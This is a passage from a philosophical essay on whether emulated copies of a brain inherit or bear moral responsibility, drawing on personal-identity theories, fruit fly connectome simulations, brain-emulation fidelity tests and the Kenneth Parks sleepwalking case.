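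Walker rejects multiple occupancy and instead distinguishes types from tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, the page contains twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but people can still read the play because it is a type with many printed tokens. Walker thinks that "the same person" is ambiguous in the same way. The bodily view is right about tokens, so the token that poisoned Owen's partner ceased to exist in August. The psychological view is right about types, so the Leeds and Bristol copies are two new tokens of the Owen type. For Walker, one person can therefore branch without two things being one thing, and a court can punish the person who committed the poisoning even though the token that did it is gone.

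This treats persons as abstract objects. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could preserve someone only if minds were abstract. Scanning a novel preserves the novel, but scanning a painting produces only an image of it. If people are more like paintings, the copies are imitations of Owen. Nekhaev (2023), in *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, also objects to making persons abstract. Nekhaev models guilt on the law of agency, so that a guilty person need not be the same person who committed the act.

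The March copy is a harder case for Walker. Owen changed a little between March and July, as everyone does over four months. If such changes are enough to produce a new type, people soon stop being the type that committed their crimes. If they are not enough, the March copy is a token of the murderer's type and seems to share his guilt. Walker could add that a guilty token must come from the one that did the killing, through the usual links of memory and character. But Pummer and Parfit already use those links, and they don't need the abstract person. Mertsalov's *In defence of the standard psychological theory* (2023) argues more generally that the standard theory can deal with branching without types, and Kochnev, in *Punish no clone*, prefers a solution based on Parfit.

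According to Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, David Shoemaker and Eric Olson think that identity over time is irrelevant to practical questions such as moral responsibility, not only in these unusual cases but in general. On this view, being the same individual might be a matter of biology, while responsibility depends on psychological relations. Shoemaker asks whether an act belongs to someone in a way that makes it fair to hold it against them. More than one person can own an act in this sense, so both September copies can own the murder. Gurba disagrees, arguing that any account of identity over time has ethical implications.

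A story in Sider's *Asymmetric personal identity* (2018) gives some support to separating the two. Walter Mitty leads a dull life by day and fights crime every night. He remembers his days at night, but not his nights by day. Sider thinks that the nighttime Mitty is responsible for what the daytime Mitty did wrong, but that the daytime Mitty has no selfish reason to care what happens to the nighttime one. Sider's own conclusion is that personal identity can hold in one direction only. Owen may similarly have gone into the August scan thinking that it would kill him and not caring what happened to any copies. This would not make the copies innocent, because their guilt depends on how they are related to what he did, not on what he hoped for.

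So the September copies do seem guilty. Continuity from the murder onwards explains this better than types do, and it also explains why the March copy isn't guilty.

### Twenty years each, or ten?

Suppose Owen deserved twenty years in prison. Parfit asks whether people like his two copies would each serve twenty years, "or only ten". Pummer argues that it is hard to justify the lower figure. If the company had run only the Leeds copy, that copy would have deserved twenty years, and it is hard to see how a computer running in Bristol could reduce what it deserves. The same reasoning applies to the Bristol copy, so each deserves the full sentence.

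The total is now forty years for one murder, although copying Owen didn't make anyone's conduct worse. Pummer imagines a killer who divides, as do all his successors, until ten rounds of division have produced 1,024 people. If each deserved twenty years, they would deserve 20,480 years in total. Humans could divide this way only through a series of bizarre accidents, but an emulation could be copied as many times as disk space allowed.

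One can accept the total because desert belongs to individuals, and no individual gets more than twenty years. Two accomplices can each deserve a full sentence for the same murder, but each of them decided to kill, whereas the copies inherited a single decision. Anyone who finds the 20,480 years absurd may prefer to reject the idea that a wrongdoer deserves a fixed amount of suffering, and can do so while still holding the copies guilty. Both copies could owe the victim's family the truth and an apology. They would owe the stolen insurance money only once between them, because liability for a debt can be shared in a way that guilt can't.

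The commenter on Schwitzgebel's post would let judges give each of many copies a small share of the punishment if the original cared only a little about each one. That might deter people like Owen, but it leaves open what each copy deserves.

### Does a responsible agent need a past?

On its first morning in September, the Leeds copy emails a witness and threatens to ruin her unless she changes her statement. It is guilty of this threat only if it can be responsible for new acts as soon as it starts running.

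Donald Davidson raised a similar question about thought. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, *Swampman*, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. But Davidson denies that it recognises anyone, because it has never met anyone before. He also denies that it means anything by the word "house", because it never learned the word from people talking about houses. He doesn't see how it could have any thoughts.

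The Leeds copy resembles Owen because a scanner recorded his brain, and Owen learned what "ruin" means from other speakers of English. If he had learned a different language, the copy would have written the email in that language. Swampman has no such history, so if Davidson is right, its words would mean nothing and it couldn't threaten a witness.

Many philosophers find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. If it does have them, could it be responsible for a threatening email sent on its first day? One answer is that it could, because it understands what a threat is, knows why threats are wrong, and would have deleted the email if it had seen a good enough reason. Harry Frankfurt held a view of this sort. He thought it doesn't matter how people came by the desires they act on, provided that they identify with them. In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, Parthemore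 and Whitby (2012) set demanding conditions for moral agency, including being alive and belonging to a moral culture, but even they accept that a moral agent could in principle have a history as odd as Swampman's.

Fischer and Ravizza disagree, because they require agents to have taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces their acts. They also require an agent's view of himself as a fair target for blame to be based on his evidence in an appropriate way, which excludes someone who got the view from an electronic implant. Swampman has this view of himself but has never had any evidence for it.

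The Leeds copy is in a better position. Owen learned as a child that his choices had effects and that other people blamed him for them, and the scan preserved both what he learned and his reasons for believing it. A surgeon who implants only the conclusion leaves out those reasons. Anyone who objects that the copy is a new individual that hasn't had time to learn anything for itself will find it hard to hold the copy guilty of the murder. If Owen's past belongs to the copy closely enough to make it a murderer, that past should also be enough to make the copy's values its own. It would be consistent to argue instead that the copy is too new to be guilty of anything.

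### The edited copy

The Bristol copy has most of the same past, but the greed that led it to steal came from a technician. Alfred Mele discusses a similar change in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who became devoted to her work over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, and her dean wants her to publish more. He has brainwashers study Ann and, without Beth's knowledge, replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. The two women now care about the same things and work equally hard, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous in living this way. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and change her values, and she is now practically unable to give up the new ones.

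Mele's condition on an agent's history doesn't require agents to have built up their values over time, but they must not have acquired them the way Beth did. The Leeds copy can meet this condition, but the Bristol copy probably can't, at least for the theft, if the edit made its greed so strong that the copy can't get rid of it. In that case the technician is to blame.

The edit doesn't remove the Bristol copy's guilt for the murder, because the copy still remembers the poisoning and has most of the traits that led to it. If the technician had changed nearly everything, there might have been nobody left continuous with the murderer. Schwitzgebel thinks such continuity is a matter of degree for imperfect backups. A technician couldn't, however, make the March copy guilty by adding memories of what happened in July. Pummer imagines using a ray to give an innocent woman a murderer's memories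 of her crime and her attitude towards it. The innocent woman would sincerely confess, but Pummer thinks she deserves no punishment, because the murder didn't cause her memories in the normal way.

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue that nobody deserves blame for anything, if earlier causes determine what people do. He presents four cases, in all of which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

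1. Neuroscientists interfere with Plum's brain by radio and so produce the selfish reasoning that leads to the murder.
2. They instead programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. A strict upbringing at home and in his community gave him this character.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

In every case, Plum satisfies the usual compatibilist conditions, such as being able to respond to reasons and acting on desires he endorses. Pereboom expects people to excuse Plum in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. The edited Bristol copy would fall somewhere between the first two cases. If Pereboom is right, neither copy deserves blame for its new acts, and Owen didn't deserve blame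 for the murder either. Pereboom would still allow people to protect themselves from all three and try to reform them.

Compatibilists can reply that the cases differ in a relevant way. On Mele's condition, the difference would be that the neuroscientists bypass Plum's capacities for reflection, whereas an ordinary upbringing develops them. A strict upbringing is harder to classify. Compatibilists can also accept that Plum is responsible in all four cases. Benjamin Matheson takes this approach in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility and Machines* (2012). He argues that a programmed agent who meets the compatibilist conditions is responsible, even if it doesn't seem so at first, and that a sufficiently complex machine could therefore be responsible too.

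Matheson's reply would make the Bristol copy responsible for the theft, which seems harsh when the edit was made only a week earlier. People make allowances for someone whose drink has been spiked, even if he can still follow an argument. But the excuse should weaken with time. If the copy can notice that it has become greedy, compare this with how it remembers being, and ask for the edit to be reversed, but does none of this for a year, it will have little reason to complain about being held responsible. If the edit has also destroyed its ability to reconsider, Mele's verdict seems right however much time passes.

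Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply Mele's account to robots in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They argue that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would not be responsible, because its designers would have given it those capacities and its values. Its history would resemble Beth's, except that the robot would have had no earlier values to replace.

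This argument mostly doesn't apply to an unedited copy of a human. The company's engineers made the Leeds copy, but they didn't choose what it would care about. Its greed came from Owen's life. The argument would be stronger if the company had scanned ten thousand people and run only the most obedient, because even without editing that copy, it would have selected the copy's values much as a designer does. Still, the person scanned would have developed those values normally, so the copy would have a weaker excuse than a robot. Anyone who regards every copy as a new individual will reject this reasoning and say that the scanner installed all of the copy's values without its consent.

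### Verdicts by theory

A dash in the table means the theory doesn't address the question. Some entries apply a theory to a case that its author didn't discuss.

| Theory | Is the March copy guilty of the murder? | Are the September copies guilty of it? | Is the unedited Leeds copy responsible for the threat? | Is the edited Bristol copy responsible for the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily identity, if guilt requires identity | No | No | – | – |
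| Parfit's no-branching identity, if guilt requires identity | No | No, but a single copy would be | – | – |
| Continuity without identity (Pummer, Shoemaker) | No | Yes, both | – | – |
| Multiple occupancy (Lewis) | No | Yes, both | – | – |
| Types and tokens (Walker) | Unclear | Yes, both | – | – |
| Present capacities suffice (Frankfurt) | – | – | Yes | Yes, if it identifies with its greed |
| Taking responsibility (Fischer and Ravizza) | – | – | Probably | Not at first |
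| No bypassing of the agent's capacities (Mele) | – | – | Yes | No, if it can't shed its greed |
| Four-case argument (Pereboom) | No | No, and neither was Owen | No | No |
| Programmed agents can be responsible (Matheson) | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Designed agents lack autonomy (Hakli and Mäkelä) | – | – | Probably | No, if the edit left it unable to revise its values |

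## The fruit fly's wiring diagram run on a computer

The stories about Ruth and Owen assumed that their imaginary scans recorded everything that matters. Scientists have now run the wiring of a real brain, a fruit fly's, on a computer. Nobody holds fruit flies morally responsible, but the results give some idea of how much of an animal's behaviour its wiring determines. Step 3 of the forum argument, that some property of the network explains moral agency, depends on this.

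### From a map of synapses to a simulation

To map a fly's brain, technicians stain it with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. According to Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the corrections took 33 person-years for the first version of FlyWire, the first complete connectome of a fly. The resulting connectome is essentially a huge table of how many synapses run from each neuron to every other.

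Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this table into a simulation of about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. Each simulated neuron has a voltage v, which rests at v₀ = −52 millivolts and follows two equations:

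dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here g is the input acting on the neuron, and time is in milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, rising if the other neuron is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. The input then fades, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting value unless it first reaches −45 millivolts, when the neuron fires and resets. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

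Every neuron has the same settings, taken from earlier research on flies. The team could adjust only one number, the 0.275, and they didn't train the network.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the signals spread through the brain and reached MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The team then shuffled the connection weights at random, keeping the distribution of weights the same. MN9 responded in every run with the real weights but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones. The response evidently depends on which neurons have the strong connections.

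The largest check used 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region. The team bred flies in which light would activate one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The simulation predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them moved it. In total, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, or 95 per cent, though guessing "no effect" every time would have got 92 right. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. Without the 106, the figure is 84 per cent, which is probably the fairest measure of what the simulation adds.

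Some of the successes were surprising. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. In the simulation these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar, and living flies behaved the same way. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae also connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Only the first group activates it strongly, both in the simulation and in real flies. The team traced the difference in the simulation to three inhibitory neurons, which can't be identified from the direct connections alone.

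The simulation's mistakes are also informative. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Activating it in the simulation does nothing, because no simulated neuron fires without a stimulus, so there is no activity to inhibit. Another type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in real flies but seems unimportant in the simulation. The team suspected that Usnea works partly through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act without synapses. When they disabled a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies reacted as if Usnea had been silent, an effect that a map of synapses could not have shown.

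### Giving the simulated brain a body

This simulation had no body, so "feeding" meant only that a motor neuron fired. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon, quoted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, says the earlier simulation predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, but that figure fits only the test of 106 cell types.

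The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain simulation by Shiu and colleagues. The simulated brain runs for 15 milliseconds, and the activity of a few output neurons sets the fly's speed and direction or starts it grooming or feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats.

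A real fly has over 1,000 neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, but Eon uses only a handful. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out the leg movements. Eon calls the fly's vision somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour. The company also says the project does not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

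In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, says the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia research campus in Virginia, thinks any random network joined to the same body in the same way might produce a walking fly. The article reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher score, but Eon's own account describes hand-chosen links and controllers that learned by imitation. Without a full description of the method, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the behaviour comes from the copied wiring.

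A simulated fly can walk realistically without a copied brain. Turaga and his colleagues had already built a virtual fly that walks and flies, described in the peer-reviewed article *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025). According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), it has 67 body segments and 102 independent kinds of joint movement, and the controllers in such body models are fairly simple compared with the brain simulations.

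In September 2026 the public discovered a newer map, the connectome of a male fly, with about 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. It includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, which should make it easier to connect a simulation to a body. Within days, people were posting videos of simulated fly brains playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. A simulated fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on a single song, made little use of visual input, and couldn't play other songs. In some projects, the software around the connectome had been trained so heavily that the connectome was irrelevant.

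### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point with a deliberately absurd combination, the brain of a worm in the body of a fly. eLife published their study, *The digital sphinx* (2026), in August with three critical reviews.

The worm is *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons and crawls by bending its body from side to side. The virtual fly's senses feed into a simulation of the worm's connectome with fixed settings. An ordinary artificial network then translates the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. Brunton's team trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, scoring it on how closely the legs followed the movements of real flies, and after training the virtual fly walked like a real one.

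The creature has no working copy of any part of a fly's brain, though someone who saw only the walking might conclude otherwise. The information about how flies walk came from the recordings used in training and is stored in the translating network.

The reviewers thought the lesson important but wanted better evidence for some of the team's claims about it. Brunton and her colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain equally well, but they didn't try one, and a reviewer asked them to test random and shuffled networks. Two reviewers also pointed out that a worm's crawling is rhythmic, like walking. The training may have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring, in which case the wiring contributed to the result. The same approach might fail for a task such as navigating by sight.

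One reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that their model was bad if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly. They couldn't have learned this by watching it walk, but they could have retrained the system with the brain's connections shuffled and checked whether it walked just as well. This is why the shuffling test that Shiu and colleagues ran on the response to sugar is more convincing than any video of a fly.

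Suppose a company scans Ruth's brain badly, then trains a second network on ten years of her emails to turn activity in the scan into words. The result might write exactly as she does, and might refuse to move a client's money. But if a scrambled scan would have done as well after the same training, Ruth's way of deliberating played no part in the refusal. The argument about replacing her neurons doesn't cover this system, because it requires each chip to do what its neuron did. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, responsibility depends on the process that produced the act, which here would be mostly the second network. That network might be responsible in its own right if it recognised and reacted to reasons, but its resemblance to Ruth wouldn't show that it did. It also wouldn't inherit her guilt for anything she had done before the scan.

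### What the map leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong each synapse is. Shiu and colleagues treated all synapses as equally strong, which worked well for two reflexes in a fly. Mineault explains that brain wiring varies little between flies, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. The fly is therefore a favourable case for this simplification. Ruth's knowledge of her clients, and of what counts as theft, probably depends on differences in synapse strength that no other bookkeeper shares.

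The map also lacks the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. The simulation gives every connection the same delay, and the team warns that it may reproduce precise timing poorly. The simulation also leaves out gap junctions, through which neurons pass electrical signals directly to one another, and the effects of neurons that don't spike.

The wiring diagram also doesn't show how chemicals alter the way whole circuits work. Eon notes that hunger, mating and recent experience all change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus, and that its virtual fly largely lacks such states. Eric Mandelbaum, whose doubts about emulated brains were discussed alongside Ruth's chips, stresses this omission in *Everything and More*. He quotes two supporters of connectomics who accept that drugs can quickly make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the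 connectome. Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol also influence aggression without appearing in the connectome. In the worm, chemicals can modulate every neuron and synapse. Scientists have had its connectome since 1986, but Mandelbaum says they still have little idea what most of its connections do.

If someone secretly drugs a man's drink and he becomes violent, he is much less to blame for what he does, even though his connectome is the same as it was an hour earlier. A copy that recorded only his connectome would leave out the drug's effects, which are what excuse him. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that wiring explains responsibility.

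Mandelbaum says supporters of emulation can either accept that some of the mind depends on biology itself or look for the relevant functions below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. The second option keeps functionalism but removes much of what made emulation attractive. Engineers were supposed to be able to copy a brain without understanding it, but if they have to copy it molecule by molecule, the task may be impossible in practice. Mandelbaum also mentions a view that part of believing something is finding contrary evidence unpleasant. If that were right, a copy without pleasant and unpleasant states would have no beliefs.

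The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Usnea shows that chemical signals can matter even in a simple reflex. But the simulation got most of its predictions right without them, so engineers may need more detail than a wiring diagram but less than a list of molecules. They might need to know which chemicals each neuron responds to and how those chemicals change its firing, but could perhaps ignore the rest of its chemistry.

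Mandelbaum worries less about the missing body, because anyone able to copy an entire brain could presumably also give it senses, limbs and some objects to use. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, agree that engineers could provide a virtual or robotic body, but insist that an emulated person would need one. The parts of the human brain that plan and judge are closely interwoven with those that sense and move. People also seem to understand abstract things through bodily ones, for instance when they think of the future as ahead of them.

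The fly gives some support to the idea that control is spread beyond the brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord together. The cells that drive muscles and organs respond mainly to sensory cells in the same part of the body, and longer connections link these local loops. A copy of the brain alone would miss many of the loops. This probably matters more for walking than for embezzlement, since Ruth could embezzle using only a keyboard.

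### Testing whether a copy is faithful

If a convincing performance isn't enough, engineers need better tests. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose testing a copy's fidelity at two levels. They define fidelity as how closely the copy corresponds to the original person. Both work for a foundation that promotes brain emulation, and they assume that emulation will succeed.

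At the network level, testers would compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which neurons fire together, and how the whole network reacts to a stimulus. Some faults would show up only at this level, such as neurons firing in unison because the simulation's time steps are too long, when nothing in the brain would make them do so.

At the level of the person, Linssen and Koene suggest standard psychological tests along with questions about private memories. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to notice from feedback that the rule for sorting cards has changed, and adapt. In the Stroop test, they see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the colour of the ink. Other tests cover language, planning, social understanding and helpfulness to others. A copy should match the original's results, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have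 trouble reading. Software that misses some synapses in a scan might damage memories, and the copy would then fail the personal questions as a patient with amnesia would.

These tests would detect a system like the digital sphinx more easily than a video would, because the worm's neurons don't fire in the same patterns as a fly's. But nobody has settled which tests are necessary or what scores are good enough, and Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. They also expect the experience of becoming an emulation to change people's desires and personality, so they suggest running the first tests immediately, before the copy has time to reflect on what has happened to it.

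A test of responsibility would have to be somewhat different. The tests of social understanding and helpfulness come closest, but a person can do well on them and still ignore moral reasons when money is at stake. Testers would do better to vary the reasons they give the copy, as the operators did when they sent the emulated Ruth an email about an auditor, and to include situations unlike any in the material used to build it. If the copy was honest where Ruth would have stolen, it would be less faithful to her but might well be responsible.

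### Small worlds and rich clubs

The forum poster hoped to find the relevant property in the network's topology. No one has mapped a whole human brain synapse by synapse, but scientists can describe a network with a few summary statistics, some of which are often associated with brains.

One is *path length*, the average number of steps along the shortest route between two units. Another is *clustering*, which measures how often a unit's neighbours are connected to each other. In the earlier network of five dots, A is connected to B and C, B to D, and C to E. Ignoring the direction of the arrows, the average path length is 2, and the clustering is zero because no dot has two neighbours that are connected. Adding a connection between B and C shortens the average path to 1.6. It also raises the average clustering to a third, because A's two neighbours are now connected, and B and C each have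 three pairs of neighbours, one of which is connected.

Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, in *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks* (1998), calculated both numbers for three real networks. The first was a network of film actors, connected if they had appeared in a film together. The second was the power grid of the western United States, in which power lines connect generators, transformers and substations. The third was the nervous system of *C. elegans*. The values in brackets in the table are for a random network with the same number of units and the same average number of connections.

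| Network | Units | Path length (random) | Clustering (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film actors | 225,226 | 3.65 (2.99) | 0.79 (0.00027) |
| Power grid | 4,941 | 18.7 (12.4) | 0.080 (0.005) |
| *C. elegans* | 282 | 2.65 (2.25) | 0.28 (0.05) |

Watts and Strogatz call a network a *small world* if its paths are almost as short as those in a random network but its clustering is much higher. All three networks qualify, though the worm's is the least clustered relative to a random network. Linssen and Lemmens mention small-worldness as one of the few general laws that describe the brain's connections, and it may well help brains work efficiently. But it can't be what makes a brain responsible, because the power grid is a small world too and isn't morally responsible for anything.

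*Hubs*, units with unusually many connections, don't distinguish brains from other networks either, since airline networks and the internet also have them. A more demanding property is the *rich club*, in which the hubs are connected to one another more densely than one would expect from their numbers of connections alone. To look for one, researchers take all the units with more than a certain number of connections and calculate what share of the possible connections between them exists. They then compare this share with the same share in random networks where every unit keeps its original number of connections.

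A rich club isn't enough to make a network a moral agent, because flies, newborns and air routes have rich clubs too and aren't moral agents. Vittoria Colizza and colleagues found rich clubs in the network of air routes between airports and in networks of scientists who write papers together (*Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks*, 2006). Martijn van den Heuvel and Olaf Sporns found one among the regions of the human brain in 2011, and Gareth Ball and colleagues found one in newborn babies (*Rich-club organization of the newborn human brain*, 2014). Albert Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 30 per cent of a fly's neurons belong to one.

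Statistics of this kind ignore what the units do, even if several are combined in the hope that only the brains of normal adults would satisfy them all. In the network of five dots, D triggered a punch and E made the body walk away. Suppose a surgeon reconnects the muscles so that D makes the body walk away and E triggers a punch. The connections among the five dots keep the same layout and strengths, so every statistic about them is unchanged. Yet an insult that used to lead mostly to a punch now leads mostly to walking away. Averages would also barely change if a human brain lost a single pathway, even one whose damage researchers have linked to crime.

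This example also counts against the more ambitious idea that the full pattern of connections inside a network is enough. How the network responds to reasons depends partly on its connections to the senses and muscles, which Eon's engineers had to choose by hand.

### What a copy of Ruth would need

The fly simulation was right in 84 per cent of the harder tests, but an overall score like this wouldn't show whether a copied person was responsible. The simulation's errors were concentrated in neurons that inhibit others or use unusual chemical signals. A copy of Ruth could similarly pass almost every test but have one fault that left her unmoved by anyone's distress. Another could be slow, forgetful and bad at card sorting but as able as ever to see why theft is wrong.

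For the copy to respond to reasons as Ruth does, engineers would have to preserve which of her neurons connect to which and how strongly, since these connections hold most of what she has learned about people and money. They would also have to reproduce the effects of the chemicals that make her tired, frightened or sympathetic, and make those effects vary with her circumstances. Signals would have to arrive in roughly the right order, though perhaps their timing need not be accurate to the millisecond. The copy would also need senses through which it could learn of reasons, and some way of acting on them.

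The copy should also be able to keep learning, which Eon's fly can't do. Without this ability, she could still refuse to steal this morning. But if her client explained how much the last theft had hurt him, she would forget by the next day, and the explanation could never make her more careful with his money.

Even this might be more than responsibility requires. Fischer and Ravizza expect an agent to recognise a pattern of reasons, but the pattern doesn't have to match anyone else's. If engineers got many of Ruth's tastes, habits and memories wrong, they might fail to copy her but still produce someone who could be blamed for their own thefts. They would need to copy her much more closely before anyone could blame the result for what Ruth herself had stolen.

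## Human brains that excuse their owners: a sleepwalker and patients with brain damage

A perfect copy of a human brain might still be blameless, because some people are excused for what they do by the state of their brains. Infants, whose brains are unfinished, are the obvious example, but a mature brain does not guarantee responsibility either. A sleepwalker with a healthy, normally wired brain can kill someone and have a complete excuse, and a few people who had always obeyed the law begin to commit crimes after a brain injury. If we can work out what these people lack, we will know more about the network property that step 3 of the forum argument depends on.

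### Kenneth Parks

One night in May 1987, a 23-year-old Canadian called Kenneth Parks fell asleep in his living room. Later he got up, drove about 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' house, stabbed his mother-in-law to death and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and told officers that he had killed someone. He had been on good terms with both victims.

Parks argued that he had been asleep throughout. Medical experts supported this at his trial, and the court acquitted him of murder and attempted murder. On appeal, the prosecution argued that the law should treat sleepwalking as a form of insanity. An insanity verdict could have led to his detention. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed with the prosecution in *R v Parks* (1992). The experts had testified that sleepwalking was not a mental illness, and the court upheld the full acquittal because Parks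 had not acted voluntarily.

Some people doubt that Parks was asleep, but the argument here depends only on the claim that a sleepwalker could do such a thing and would not be to blame for it.

Parks's neurons had practically the same connections that night as the evening before, at about the same strength. If he had killed the same woman while awake, with the same wiring, he would have been a murderer. The activity in his brain had changed. Specialists describe sleepwalking as a partial awakening from deep sleep, in which some parts of the brain behave as if awake while others stay asleep. Like the man with the spiked drink, Parks had an excuse that his connectome would not have shown, but his brain entered this partly awake state on its own, without a drug.

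So even the complete wiring of a normal adult, with every connection at its proper strength, isn't enough for responsibility. The brain also has to be running in the right way. Parks's brain kept a car on the road for 23 kilometres. It responded to bends and junctions but apparently not to the fact that the woman in front of him was someone he cared about.

### Why a sleepwalker can't consult his values

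The philosopher Neil Levy uses Parks as an example in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). He argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that make it right or wrong. By "conscious" he means that the information is available throughout the mind, so Ruth could meet his condition without feeling anything.

Levy relies on *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly unconsciously, such as recognising faces, guiding the hands and retrieving memories. Each process has only limited access to what the others are doing. Information from them competes for a place in a shared workspace, and the brain "broadcasts" whatever wins to all of them. Conscious states are the ones broadcast in this way. The theory has rivals, and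 experiments comparing it with one of them had mixed results.

Suppose Ruth is looking through a list of accounts and her eyes pass over a client's name. Her brain may register the name without broadcasting it, which might make her a little quicker to recognise the name later. If her brain does broadcast it, she can remember that the client is ill, change her plans for the afternoon and mention him to a colleague. She can also notice that what she was about to do to his account conflicts with her idea of herself as an honest person.

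This last step matters most to Levy. According to a review of his book in The Philosophers' Magazine, broadcasting lets the brain's subsystems work together, so that people can deliberate, respond flexibly to many kinds of stimuli and compare what they are about to do with their long-term values. If the brain doesn't broadcast what someone is doing, most of his values can't affect his actions. Parks could carry out familiar routines such as driving, but his affection for his mother-in-law could not stop him from attacking her, because his brain didn't broadcast the information that he was doing so.

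Fischer and Ravizza would reach the same verdict on different grounds. They ask whether the process that produced the act responds to reasons, and something other than ordinary deliberation moved Parks's hands. Levy's account may explain why that process was so unresponsive to them.

### Attitudes that stay in the background

Levy also makes the more ambitious claim that people who are wide awake aren't responsible for acts caused by attitudes they are unconscious of. For example, a manager might sincerely support equality but unconsciously associate men with careers and women with families. Because of this, he rates a male applicant above an equally good female one without knowing why. On Levy's view, he isn't to blame for acting on the association.

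According to one common theory, people are responsible for acts that express their "real self". Levy thinks that a person's real self consists of all their attitudes, so no single attitude expresses it until the person can compare that attitude with the rest. This comparison requires broadcasting. He adds that an association between men and careers is morally neutral in itself, much like a belief about statistics, even though it can lead to unfair decisions. According to another common theory, responsibility requires control. Levy argues that people can't revise an attitude in response to reasons while they are unconscious of it.

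The reviewer objects that many attitudes stay in the background only because nothing has prompted people to think about them. If the manager cared enough about equality, he might have examined how he judges applicants and discovered the problem. His failure to do so may show that his other attitudes tolerate the bias, in which case it does belong to him. Responsibility might also require no more control than the ability to bring an attitude to mind and revise it. Not every unconscious attitude is like a belief about statistics. Someone who always pursues his own interests without thinking about it may be unaware of the attitude behind his behaviour, but that attitude includes a disregard for other people, which is the kind of thing that others resent.

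This is convincing for the selfish man, and it fits King and Carruthers's example of the wife who forgot her anniversary because it didn't matter enough to her. It is less convincing for the manager, because someone can care deeply about equality and still have a bias that ordinary reflection doesn't reveal. In that case, his failure to find the bias is poor evidence that he approves of it.

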